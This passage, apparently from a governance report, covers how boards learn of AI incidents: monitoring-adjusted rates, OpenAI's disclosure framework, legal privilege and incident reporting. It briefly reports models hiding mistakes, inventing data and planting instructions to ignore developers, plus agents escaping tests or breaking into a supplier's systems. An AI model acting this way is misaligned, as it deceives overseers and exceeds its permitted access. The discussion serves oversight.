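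| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Confirmed incidents | 9 | 12 |
| Raw rate per million runs | 9 | 6 |
| Share of runs monitored | 80% | 40% |
| Number of runs monitored | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Adjusted rate per million runs | 11.25 | 15 |

The adjusted rate is the raw rate divided by the share of runs that the company monitored, which gives 11.25 (9 ÷ 0.8) for the first quarter and 15 (6 ÷ 0.4) for the second. The company monitored 800,000 runs in each quarter and found 9 incidents in the first and 12 in the second. The raw rate fell only because the total number of runs rose by a million while the number monitored stayed the same. At the adjusted rate, the company missed about two incidents in the first quarter and about 18 of 30 in the second.

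The adjustment assumes that unmonitored runs resemble monitored ones. If the company kept its monitors on the most dangerous work when coverage fell, the unmonitored runs were probably safer and the true rate was below 15. If it had just given a new group of research agents wide permissions and no monitoring, the true rate could be much higher. The calculation also assumes that every confirmed incident was found through monitoring, so managers should leave out customer complaints about unmonitored runs and report them separately. It does not include incidents in monitored runs that the monitors did not detect, which the company has to estimate by other means.

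The incident counts, nine and 12, are also small. If the underlying rate in monitored runs had stayed the same, chance alone would split the 21 incidents at least this unevenly about two times in three. The board therefore cannot conclude that the agents became more dangerous, but managers have no evidence of an improvement either, and the company left 1.2 million runs unmonitored in the second quarter, up from 200,000 in the first. Directors should ask what the agents were doing in those runs and when monitoring will catch up. They can do this only if every trend figure comes with the number of runs and the share that the company monitored.

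### OpenAI's process for telling the public

In September 2026, after criticism over the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduced a process for sorting and publishing incidents, along with six reports on its models' behaviour. The company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported that an incident can qualify without causing harm or forming part of a wider pattern. The process can therefore cover near misses.

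Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They place the case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
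| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving other organisations | No fixed deadline |

Fried and Sabin (2026) add in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but can delay details for security or legal reasons. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them.

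Much of this would work well inside a company. Staff can report a suspicion before they can prove it, reviewers have to consider what they don't know, and simple cases don't wait behind difficult ones. But the most serious cases are likely to take the longest. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A company can reasonably delay informing the public, since early details may be wrong or help another attacker. A board, however, needs the shortest deadline for the most serious incidents.

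Public disclosure therefore cannot replace board notice. Even the fastest track takes more than a calendar week, which is too slow for deciding whether to stop a test. A company can also tell directors things it has good reason to keep from the public, because directors must protect its confidential information. A board adopting this process should set separate deadlines for notifying directors and let employees who lose an appeal to senior leadership take it to the safety committee.

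OpenAI's six published cases show how a board might separate urgent incidents from routine ones. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. Directors could probably read about that in a quarterly report if it affected nobody outside the company. An unreleased model from the company's Astra family wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Directors should be told about a case like this immediately, because the model was undermining a way of controlling it.

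The six reports also show why directors need to know both when an incident happened and when staff detected it. OpenAI described the reports as covering behaviour it had observed over the past six months, but the earliest case dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both statements can be true if staff noticed the case long after it happened, and separate dates would show whether they did.

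OpenAI cautioned that the reports did not show how often its models misbehaved. CNA also reported that they did not include every case it knew about. Directors need the complete count and a rate, which they cannot get from a selection of published cases.

### The objection that boards will drown in detail

Managers can reasonably object that directors already receive hundreds of pages before a meeting and will miss important pages if the company adds more. Preparing reports also takes engineers away from repairs, and directors who read too much technical detail may try to run the engineering team. If directors overlook a warning on page 300 of a long report, a shareholder may later cite it in a red-flag claim against them.

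The objection is a good reason to keep raw logs out of the board papers, but not to make the summaries vague. SolarWinds's figure of 94 incident responses is quick to read, but a director can learn almost nothing from it without severity ratings, causes or a comparison with the year before.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give the public short summaries about their internal models and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They want to protect trade secrets and security, and the same arrangement can also save directors time. The full board would receive one page of figures and a page on each incident above the threshold. The safety committee would also get a line on each lesser incident, and its members could open the log when something looked wrong. In a quarter with 12 confirmed incidents, two of them above the threshold, the committee would read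 about four pages.

Managers should be free to shorten the account in each field but not to delete a field. An entry such as "We do not know how the agent got the password" takes up only one line but may be the most useful on the page. Managers should also state at the top whether they want directors to make a decision and by when.

The board has to decide how much it wants to read. Under the 2013 risk reporting principles of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, a bank's board determines what reports it needs and should tell managers when they provide the wrong amount or type of information. A safety committee could review its reports once a year, dropping figures that have never led to a question and adding information it has repeatedly had to request.

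Companies that depend less on AI can give directors much less incident data. A hospital group could expand its existing patient-safety report to include missed tumours, the number of scans and the share of scans that a doctor checked. A clothing retailer's audit committee might need only a yearly paragraph about the company's chatbot, and a phone call if the chatbot starts wrongly denying refunds.

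## How legal caution keeps incident data from the board

Reports reach directors only if someone writes them and someone else passes them on. After an accident, lawyers often advise a company to write and share fewer reports, because its opponents may later obtain them.

Most of the evidence on how legal caution restricts incident data comes from cyberattacks. Hacked companies often call a lawyer first, partly because their insurers direct them to one, and the lawyer then runs the technical investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

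Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied the effects through 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic consultants who work out how an attack happened. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. The researchers took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent all interviewees a summary to correct.

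### Lawyers decide who hears the findings

A lawyer who wants to protect an investigation usually hires the investigators herself, under a contract that the hacked company also signs. The investigators report to her, and she decides who else sees their work. Some lawyers insist on being included in every email and call. They have good reason, because a company needs to examine its own mistakes without handing the analysis to its opponents, and courts protect a consultant's work only if it helps a lawyer give advice or prepare for a lawsuit.

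Investigators then come to treat the lawyer as their client. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that his firm called the hacked company the "client's client". A few specialist law firms control much of the work, and investigators were wary of suggesting tests the lawyers had not asked for. A director may therefore receive a report that leaves out a question because the investigators did not want to annoy the law firm by raising it.

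Most of the lawyers interviewed also limited important discussions to a "control group" of senior decision-makers. The employees who knew the company's systems best often joined a call, answered questions and had to leave before the main discussion. The lawyers feared that sharing information widely would make an investigation look like ordinary business, which would weaken the claim that it was legal work. A control group chosen for a lawsuit may include the chief executive and the head of security but no directors.

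### Findings that nobody writes down

Lawyers may advise against a written incident report because an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that 75 per cent of his cases produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and that no more than 25 per cent have since. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5 per cent of cases, because it would "document all the screw ups".

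Written recommendations worried lawyers even more. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of a later attack can point to the other six. Some also complained that consultants padded their lists with generic advice or used them to sell more services. Many thought oral recommendations were enough.

Most of the investigators thought oral advice was not enough, and several lawyers agreed. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person who hears the advice may soon leave the company. Without written advice, technical managers also lose a document they could use to ask senior executives for money. When lawyers passed on recommendations themselves, they often made mistakes or left things out.

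Lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report when a company had strong security and was hacked anyway, and less willing when the company had been careless or expected a lawsuit, so the written reports are not a random sample of incidents. Suppose a company has 20 incidents, five of which involve serious failures by its own staff. Its lawyers approve written reports on ten of the other 15 incidents but on only one of the five serious failures. A board that reads all 11 reports will find a serious failure in 9 per cent of them, although 25 per cent of the company's incidents involved one.

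Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. They recruited heavily from law firms that insurers recommend, which were especially likely to avoid written reports. They did not interview companies' own general counsels, who often decide what a board sees. The study covers cyberattacks, not AI, and focuses mostly on what technical staff, insurers and regulators fail to learn. One interviewee mentioned an outside lawyer presenting recommendations at a board meeting, so lawyers sometimes bring directors the findings themselves. The study is good evidence that lawyers suppress written findings, but only indirect evidence that directors don't receive those findings.

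### Banned words and thin minutes

When lawyers do allow a report, they usually edit it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers also toned down security assessments done before any attack, and one said that especially negative assessments never reached the client.

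Some of this editing makes reports more accurate. In one case, a chief executive decided that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack began before anyone broke into that machine. In another, a preliminary report accused the company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", a broad claim for a technician to make early in an investigation. Security firms may also exaggerate dangers to win more work.

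Legal editing does harm when it removes facts along with dramatic language. If an engineer writes that an AI agent "escaped its test environment" and a lawyer changes this to "reached an additional network location", the sentence is still true, but a director may not realise that a safeguard failed.

Lawyers edit board minutes in a similar way. Many want the minutes to list the subjects, papers and decisions without recording who said what. Directors speak more freely if nobody is quoting them, and a shareholder who obtains the minutes could take a half-formed remark out of context. But a director who missed the meeting learns almost nothing from an entry such as "the general counsel briefed the board on a legal matter". Six months later, nobody can check from it whether managers promised a repair or when it was due. Such minutes can also hurt the directors they are meant to protect, as Blue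 Bell's board found when judges saw that its minutes didn't mention listeria.

### The incentive not to know

Many reporting deadlines start when a company reaches a conclusion, so a company can gain time by delaying that conclusion. Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists.

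Lawyers have legitimate reasons to move slowly. Early facts are often wrong, and a false alarm can frighten customers and investors. "Material" and "defect" are legal terms, which an engineer on night duty should not have to apply alone. Regulators and legislators have tried to prevent stalling. The federal securities rule requires companies to decide whether an attack is material "without unreasonable delay", and the deadline in New York's RAISE Act can start running before the developer has reached a formal conclusion.

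Directors have their own reason to avoid bad news, because a shareholder who sues them for ignoring red flags must show that they knew about the danger. Injury suits can create a similar incentive. In California, an employer generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or senior policymaker knew about it in advance, authorised it or later approved it. A lawyer may therefore see an advantage in having staff below that level handle an accident.

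Keeping incident data from the board gives less legal protection than it seems to. Courts normally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's own knowledge, so the company may owe ordinary damages whether or not the board knew. Directors who respond to a danger usually defeat a claim that they ignored red flags, so ignorance mostly protects directors who would not have acted on the data.

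A lawyer defending the company in an injury suit can see how a frank memo to the board would damage her case. The memo might also prevent an accident, but that benefit is harder to see, and she isn't advising directors on their duty of oversight. If nobody else at the company is responsible for weighing that benefit, the company will usually follow her advice not to write the memo.

### How courts decide whether an incident report is protected

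A company that wants to withhold a report has to prove that the report is legally protected. For work-product protection, many federal courts ask whether the company expected a lawsuit when it had the report written, and whether it would have produced much the same report anyway. After a serious incident, companies can usually show that they expected to be sued, but they often lose on the second question because any business would need to know how an intruder got in, even if it expected no lawsuit.

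Attorney-client privilege covers a consultant's report if the consultant was helping a lawyer give legal advice. The standard example is an accountant who puts a client's finances into a form the lawyer can understand. If the company mainly wanted the consultant's own expertise, the privilege does not apply.

Judges infer a report's real purpose from who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what the contract covered, whether the report recommends repairs, and who received it. They may weigh these facts differently, so a lawyer cannot be sure at the start of an investigation whether the report will be protected.

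Capital One lost data on 100 million customers in 2019. It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate attacks. After the breach, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three signed an agreement for Mandiant to provide the same services, now "as directed by counsel". Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise, and it then went to the bank's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its outside accountant. Capital One paid for the work partly from a fund for "business critical" expenses, and in December 2019 it relabelled Mandiant's fees as legal costs, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

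Customers sued and asked for the report. In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand it over, and Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in June (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). He relied mainly on the two contracts, which described the same work, and found that Capital One had not shown that Mandiant would have written a different report if the lawyers had not been involved.

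The magistrate judge took the report's wide circulation as a sign that Capital One needed it for business and regulatory reasons, which counted against the bank. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* quotes his view that sharing the report did "not necessarily constitute a waiver". Trenga agreed with this approach and did not rule on waiver. Neither judge treated the directors separately from the employees, regulators and accountant, so the case does not settle whether sharing the report with the board alone would have mattered.

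The law firm Clark Hill suffered a cyberattack in 2017, and a former client, Guo Wengui, sued over the publication of his confidential information. The firm's outside lawyers had hired the consultancy Duff & Phelps, and Clark Hill claimed that this was a legal investigation separate from the work of its usual security company, eSentire. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the claim. Judge James Boasberg found no evidence that eSentire had ever produced findings of its own. The Duff & Phelps report contained pages of advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with "select members" of its leadership and IT team and with the FBI. Boasberg did not say whether those leaders sat on a board or decide whether giving the report to the FBI waived any legal protection for it.

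Later in 2021, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled against the convenience-store chain Rutter's. As Schwarcz and colleagues describe the case, the investigators' contract suggested the lawyers did not yet know whether there had been a breach, which made it harder to argue that they expected a lawsuit. Rutter's paid the investigators directly, its IT staff worked beside them, and the investigators gave their report straight to the company.

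Experian, a credit-reporting company, had won a similar dispute in 2017. Its internal response team had received only a redacted version of Mandiant's report. The judge reasoned that Experian would have given the team the full report if it had been mainly for investigating or repairing the breach.

| Case | Who received the report | How the judge treated the sharing | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
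| Experian (2017) | Outside lawyers, who shared it with the company; the response team got a redacted version | Holding back the full version suggested a legal purpose | Yes |
| Capital One (2020) | Outside lawyers, then the legal department, board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the accountant | Evidence of business and regulatory needs | No |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside and in-house lawyers, selected leaders and IT staff, the FBI | Evidence of uses beyond litigation | No |
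| Rutter's (2021) | The company, directly from the investigators | Evidence that the purpose was not mainly legal | No |

These rulings give lawyers a reason to withhold a full report from the people who could use it to prevent the next incident. Directors differ from a response team because they supervise the company and may need the report to decide whether to sue, settle or dismiss an executive. None of the four rulings was based on a board having read the report.

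### Rulings since 2021

Courts have continued to order companies to hand over technical reports. In December 2023, a federal judge in Washington State ordered the hotel and restaurant chain McMenamins to produce a consultant's report on a ransomware attack, even though the company's lawyers had hired the consultant.

A case against the Australian telephone company Optus involved the board more directly. Optus lost data on millions of customers in 2022, and its board approved an outside review by Deloitte. Optus later claimed legal privilege over the review, saying it was mainly for legal advice. The Federal Court of Australia rejected the claim in November 2023, partly because the board's resolution did not mention a legal purpose and the chief executive had publicly presented the review as a way to learn what had gone wrong. Optus lost its appeal in 2024. The directors' reasons for ordering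 the review counted against Optus, but the case does not show that a report loses privilege when directors read it.

A US appeals court then took a more generous view of what boards may do with legal advice. Lawyers for FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and for a committee of its independent directors had investigated the company's part in a bribery scandal. A trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to hand over the investigation materials because the company had used the results for business decisions, such as dismissing executives. In October 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit blocked the order, holding that the privilege depends on whether a company sought legal advice, not on how it later used that advice. The ruling may not help a company whose engineers have studied a software failure, because FirstEnergy's investigation was carried out by lawyers and concerned possible crimes.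 But it weakens the argument, at least in the four states the court covers, that directors lose the privilege by acting on their lawyers' advice.

### Law-firm advice on sharing with boards

Some lawyers conclude from the cases that companies should share less internally. *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a guide for companies by the law firm Shumaker, Loop & Kendrick, warns that "broad internal sharing" weakens both protections and can lead to waiver. It lists boards among the recipients of such sharing, along with large groups of staff, regulators and insurers. It recommends limiting legal memos to the litigation team and "essential executives", and using oral briefings for the most sensitive legal analysis.

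The warning about waiver seems too strong for boards. A company usually waives the attorney-client privilege by sharing legal advice with outsiders. Some courts have also found a waiver when a company shared advice with employees who did not need it, but directors who supervise the response to a serious incident will normally need it. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company may keep it unless the material reaches an opponent. As Capital One shows, the risk is that a judge will treat sending a report to the board, along with other evidence, as a sign that the report had a business purpose.

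A cautious lawyer could reply that even a small risk matters when the stakes are high. Capital One later settled its customers' claims for $190 million. The law firm also says that the goal is "not to hide adverse facts" and suggests separate, unprivileged updates for those who run the business. A company that followed all this advice could keep its directors well informed. But a busy general counsel might take the board off the circulation list and never arrange the separate update.

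Withholding the report may also hurt the company's own directors more than its opponents. People who sue over a cyberattack can often obtain the computer logs and hire an expert to analyse them. Directors rarely have their own expert, so they depend more on the written report.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM began recalling small cars in February 2014 because their ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. A compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to act. His team interviewed more than 230 people. His law firm had worked for GM before, so some critics questioned his independence.

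Valukas found that GM had trained employees writing about safety to use "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". NHTSA separately published a 2008 GM presentation that listed 69 words to avoid. Some, such as "Kevorkianesque", did not belong in an engineering report, but the list also included "defect" and "safety". GM could defend the advice as a request for facts instead of emotion, but describing a problem as a "defect" could oblige the company to report it to NHTSA within five working days. In May 2014, GM agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for reporting the ignition switch defect too late.

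Several employees told Valukas that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. He did not establish that a lawyer had told them not to take notes. Even if no lawyer had, the belief spread and had the same effect as an instruction, which suggests that a general counsel who wants notes has to say so.

GM's lawyers also had information that could have alerted the board. They settled lawsuits over crashes in which airbags had failed, and outside lawyers warned some of them that a jury might award punitive damages. Together the cases suggested a dangerous part, but each lawyer could treat a settlement as one more closed case. Only settlements above $5 million needed the general counsel's approval, and he did not learn about the ignition switch until early February 2014. The directors first heard about it that month, after managers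 had decided on the recall.

Legal caution was probably not the main cause of the delay. Engineers had known since the mid-2000s that the cars could stall, but classed this as an inconvenience to customers because they did not realise that a stall disabled the airbags. An engineer then approved a stronger switch without changing its part number, which misled colleagues investigating why older cars crashed more often. Valukas also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and nobody carried it out. Clearer wording and better notes would not have prevented these mistakes, though they might have exposed them sooner.

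The shareholders' derivative suit described earlier failed, even though news about the switch had not reached the board through its reporting system. A company can therefore leave its directors uninformed for years without the directors facing legal consequences, which gives them little reason to ask what cases the lawyers are settling.

### Wells Fargo's count of dismissals

Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people in its retail division over improper sales. The directors learned only in September 2016, when regulators announced settlements with the bank, that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years. The two figures may not cover the same period or kinds of misconduct, but a director who heard only the first would have had little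 idea how large the problem was.

In April 2017, the bank's independent directors published a report on the affair, prepared with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. They mainly blamed the head of the retail division, who disliked scrutiny and played down the problem. The bank also gave its divisions so much independence that central departments struggled to see the overall pattern. Human resources staff handled many dismissals, but nobody combined the figures and explained to the board what they meant.

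Wells Fargo's lawyers concentrated on how much the bank might have to pay in fines, damages and refunds, which they expected to be modest. They did not recognise that thousands of dismissals pointed to a failure throughout the division. The independent directors did not accuse them of hiding the number of dismissals to protect the bank in court, so the case is better evidence of narrow legal thinking than of deliberate secrecy.

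The directors who commissioned the report had an incentive to blame managers, because shareholders were suing the board. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed, partly because the directors had received other warnings. The parties later settled for $240 million. But the report's central comparison does not depend on the directors' memories, because the figure of 230 appeared in the committee's own papers.

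### Meta's lawyers and safety research

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on the safety of children using its virtual-reality products. They said the practice began after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

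A court considered similar evidence in a separate case, in which the attorney general of the District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to young people on its social networks. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ordered Meta to produce some of the messages between researchers and lawyers that the attorney general had requested. She found that the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit parts of their findings on harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which ends attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed, called the messages routine legal discussions, and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

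The ruling decided only whether Meta had to produce the messages, not whether it had broken the law. Judge Williams had more evidence than the public does because she could consider the messages themselves, but neither she nor the employees established what Meta's directors received. But if lawyers did remove findings at the research stage, the directors could not have recovered them by asking for the final reports. Meta also had a commercial reason to avoid bad news about young users, so people other than its lawyers may also have wanted softer findings.

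### How much of this applies to AI developers

Little direct public evidence shows that lawyers at frontier developers have kept AI incident data from directors. The former OpenAI directors who complained about poor information blamed Sam Altman, not the company's lawyers. In its published account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes a slow technical response and does not blame legal advice.

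The fullest record from a company that operated AI systems comes from Cruise, and it points mostly to causes other than legal caution. The investigators blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and hostility towards regulators. The chief legal officer went into briefings with officials without knowing that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and so could not have deliberately withheld that fact.

The lack of evidence from frontier developers is only mildly reassuring, because when lawyers keep an investigation confidential, outsiders do not see what the board missed. The public learned about GM and Wells Fargo because their boards published investigations, and about Meta because employees spoke out and a judge ordered disclosure. Frontier developers have been through fewer such investigations. They use the same kinds of lawyers as other large companies and face the same rules on privilege,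 so they have probably picked up some of these habits.

AI companies may also find it easier to avoid written conclusions, because the cause of a model's behaviour is often uncertain. An engineer can truthfully write that nobody knows why an agent broke out of a test, and a lawyer can honestly advise waiting for more evidence before calling it a loss of control. Directors should be suspicious if the company keeps using the agent without assigning anyone to find the cause.

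Insurers could counter this legal caution by giving AI companies a reason to put incident findings in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim over an AI incident. A company that had told its investigators to write nothing down could then have trouble collecting on its claim.

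## Informing directors without losing legal confidentiality

In Delaware, a manager usually cannot refuse to show directors an incident report because it is privileged. The privilege belongs to the company, and its directors normally count as clients of its lawyers too. But a court hearing an injury suit may order the company to hand over what the board read, so someone has to decide what goes into each document before anyone writes it.

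### What a director may see

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute lets any director examine the company's "books and records, and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper. Delaware amended the section in March 2025, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025). It now limits most shareholder requests to a list of formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. The amended text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not limit directors to that list, so a director can ask for an engineer's incident log.

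A director loses this right when she leaves the board, and she can't ask for everything. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from a 2016 case that a request for "all communications" may fail because it includes everyday exchanges. A director who wants to know about an escaped agent should ask for the log, the investigation report and the messages in which managers decided what to do.

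The leading case on directors' access to legal advice is *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group who was affiliated with a large shareholder, sued his fellow directors over a plan to restructure the company's finances. *Court Orders Company to Provide Privileged Communications to Dissident Director* (O'Bryan, 2013) explains that the Court of Chancery ordered lawyers for the company and for a special committee to give Kalisman their communications with the other directors, as well as law firms' internal messages. Kalisman had sat on the special committee. Reed Smith (2013) noted that the court did not give him the advice to a sub-committee on which he had not served.

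Vice Chancellor Laster called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered in nature". All directors are responsible for managing the company, he reasoned, so they are joint clients when its lawyers advise it. He recognised three exceptions:

- The people concerned can agree in advance to limit a director's access.
- The board can openly appoint a special committee, which can keep its lawyers' advice private as far as its work requires.
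- The board or a committee can withhold advice from a director whose conflict with the company is so plain that she can no longer reasonably expect its lawyer to be acting for her.

Managers at WeWork, an office company, tried to use the last exception on their own authority. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to try to buy up to $3 billion of WeWork's shares but called off the purchase in April 2020. Two directors on a special committee sued SoftBank in WeWork's name. The board then appointed two temporary directors, at $250,000 each for two months, who concluded that the committee had no authority to sue. The committee asked what the managers and their lawyers had said to each other about these appointments. The managers, led by a chief executive SoftBank had chosen, refused, arguing that the committee was now the company's opponent.

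Bouchard (2020), in *In re WeWork Litigation*, ordered WeWork's managers to hand over their communications with lawyers. The board had never decided to withhold anything, and managers cannot make that decision for it. The managers had warned that executives would consult lawyers less freely if both factions of the board could read these communications. Bouchard accepted that this might happen but held that the board's authority took priority.

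A general counsel is wrong to say that privilege forbids her to inform the board. Her professional duties may even require her to do so. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a company's lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company serious harm must normally report the matter to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary.

An AI incident rarely puts a director in conflict with the company, but it could if an agent broke into a business that a director runs. The board could then openly exclude that director from legal advice about the resulting claim and keep informing the other directors.

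Lawyers have better reason to worry about directors passing legal advice to others. In a dispute at FairXchange, a trading-technology company, a director passed privileged material to the investment funds that put him on the board, and the company tried to make the funds destroy the material. According to McCarter & English, the Court of Chancery started from the rule that directors are joint clients and treated the funds as sharing their director's access. An AI developer with investors on its board can agree on limits to such sharing before an incident happens.

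Board observers are not directors and have no rights under section 220(d). Sharing the company's legal advice with them may also risk waiving privilege, though a written agreement about shared legal interests and confidentiality reduces the risk.

### Facts are not privileged

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished facts from legal communications in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, was investigating suspicious payments abroad. Its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed employees, and the federal tax authority demanded their answers. The court held that attorney-client privilege covered what employees at any level had told the lawyers, because lawyers need the facts to give sound advice.

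The court also rejected a "control group" test, which would have protected only communications with senior managers who acted on the advice. It pointed out that lawyers' advice often matters most to the employees who have to apply it. Lawyers who exclude those employees are more cautious than federal law requires, though a few states, including Illinois, kept the older test.

But the company could not hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer. The court agreed that a client "may not refuse to disclose any relevant fact within his knowledge". The tax authority could question Upjohn's employees and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Similarly, an injured person's lawyer can ask an engineer under oath whether an agent used a stolen password, but not what the engineer told the company's lawyer about it.

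Litigants sometimes read the *Upjohn* passage too broadly. In a 2025 Colorado case, a former deputy sheriff cited it to demand notes made by a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) treats this as a misreading, because the notes record communications, even if they are full of facts.

Legal privilege does not protect facts, so a company does not waive it by telling directors the facts. But writing them down creates a risk in litigation. An opponent can read a frank board paper to a jury more easily than it can present the testimony of a dozen engineers, and the paper can prompt questions the opponent might not otherwise have known to ask.

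Directors also need a document they can show a judge. If the only account of an incident is in a privileged memo, they can keep the memo secret and be unable to use it as evidence, or produce it and risk having to disclose related advice. Courts object when a party relies on privileged material to support its case but withholds related material as privileged.

### Two investigations with different jobs

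A two-track investigation separates the facts that the company needs to run its business from the advice that it needs on its legal position.

| | Factual track | Legal track |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Head of safety or the safety committee | General counsel, or a lawyer hired by the committee |
| Purpose | Find the cause, repair it, and inform directors and regulators | Advise on legal duties, claims and defences |
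| Who does the work | Engineers and the company's usual outside testers | Lawyers, with their own technical consultant if they need one |
| What the document contains | Events, causes, repairs and open questions | Reporting duties, likely claims and possible settlements |
| Who receives it | Directors, staff making repairs and, where required, regulators | Directors, the general counsel and staff who must act on the advice |

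The best-known example followed the 2013 theft of customer data from the retailer Target. According to JD Supra, Target hired one Verizon team to investigate in the ordinary course of business, and its lawyers hired another to help them advise the company. The plaintiffs, who included banks, argued that Target would have had to investigate and fix the breach even if nobody had sued, according to the law firm Hunton.

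In *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes let Target withhold most of the disputed documents. One reason, according to Bricker's *Target's recent win provides guidance for cybersecurity discovery*, was that the plaintiffs could find much of what they wanted in the documents Target had disclosed. Disclosing factual material therefore helped Target protect its legal material. But sending a business update to directors does not make it privileged, and Keyes ordered Target to produce the chief executive's email updates to the board about the breach because they contained no legal advice.

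Clark Hill claimed to have run separate legal and business investigations, but the court rejected this because only the lawyers' consultant had produced any findings. Capital One also failed to keep its report confidential, because its lawyers had hired the bank's existing contractor to do the same work as before.

A company can detect most false splits between its factual and legal investigations by asking whether, without the legal report, engineers could still repair the fault and directors could still decide what to do. If they could not, the lawyers are running the company's ordinary investigation, whatever they call it. The company should give each investigation its own written instructions, staff and budget, and it must finish the factual one. Lawyers can correct errors in the factual report, but they should not move findings from it to the legal report.

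Target's two teams came from one firm, which now looks risky. Milch (2021), in *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, adds a practical reason to hire a new firm, which is that a consultant may find it hard to judge its own earlier advice. An outside firm that tested an agent before release has the same problem when it investigates why the tests missed a fault. Milch, a former general counsel of Verizon, dislikes the two-team arrangement altogether because it separates reports that people need to read together.

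After a software failure, a company that relied on lawyers alone to investigate would have to keep the findings from many of its engineers to preserve privilege, and its directors would have no account that they could safely show a court. The FirstEnergy ruling, which might tempt companies to put everything on the legal track, concerned an investigation into a bribery scandal rather than a software failure. Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025) quotes the appeals court as writing that there is "no such thing as legal advice without facts". The court has since declined to reconsider, according to National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Grants Extraordinary Relief in FirstEnergy Discovery Dispute* (2026).

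Two full technical investigations are expensive, and an opponent can exploit any difference between them. For most incidents, a company can do one technical investigation and have a lawyer write a short memo that takes its facts from the findings.

### One incident, three documents

Suppose an AI developer's agent breaks into the computers of the company's payroll supplier. The head of safety writes this paper for the board's safety committee:

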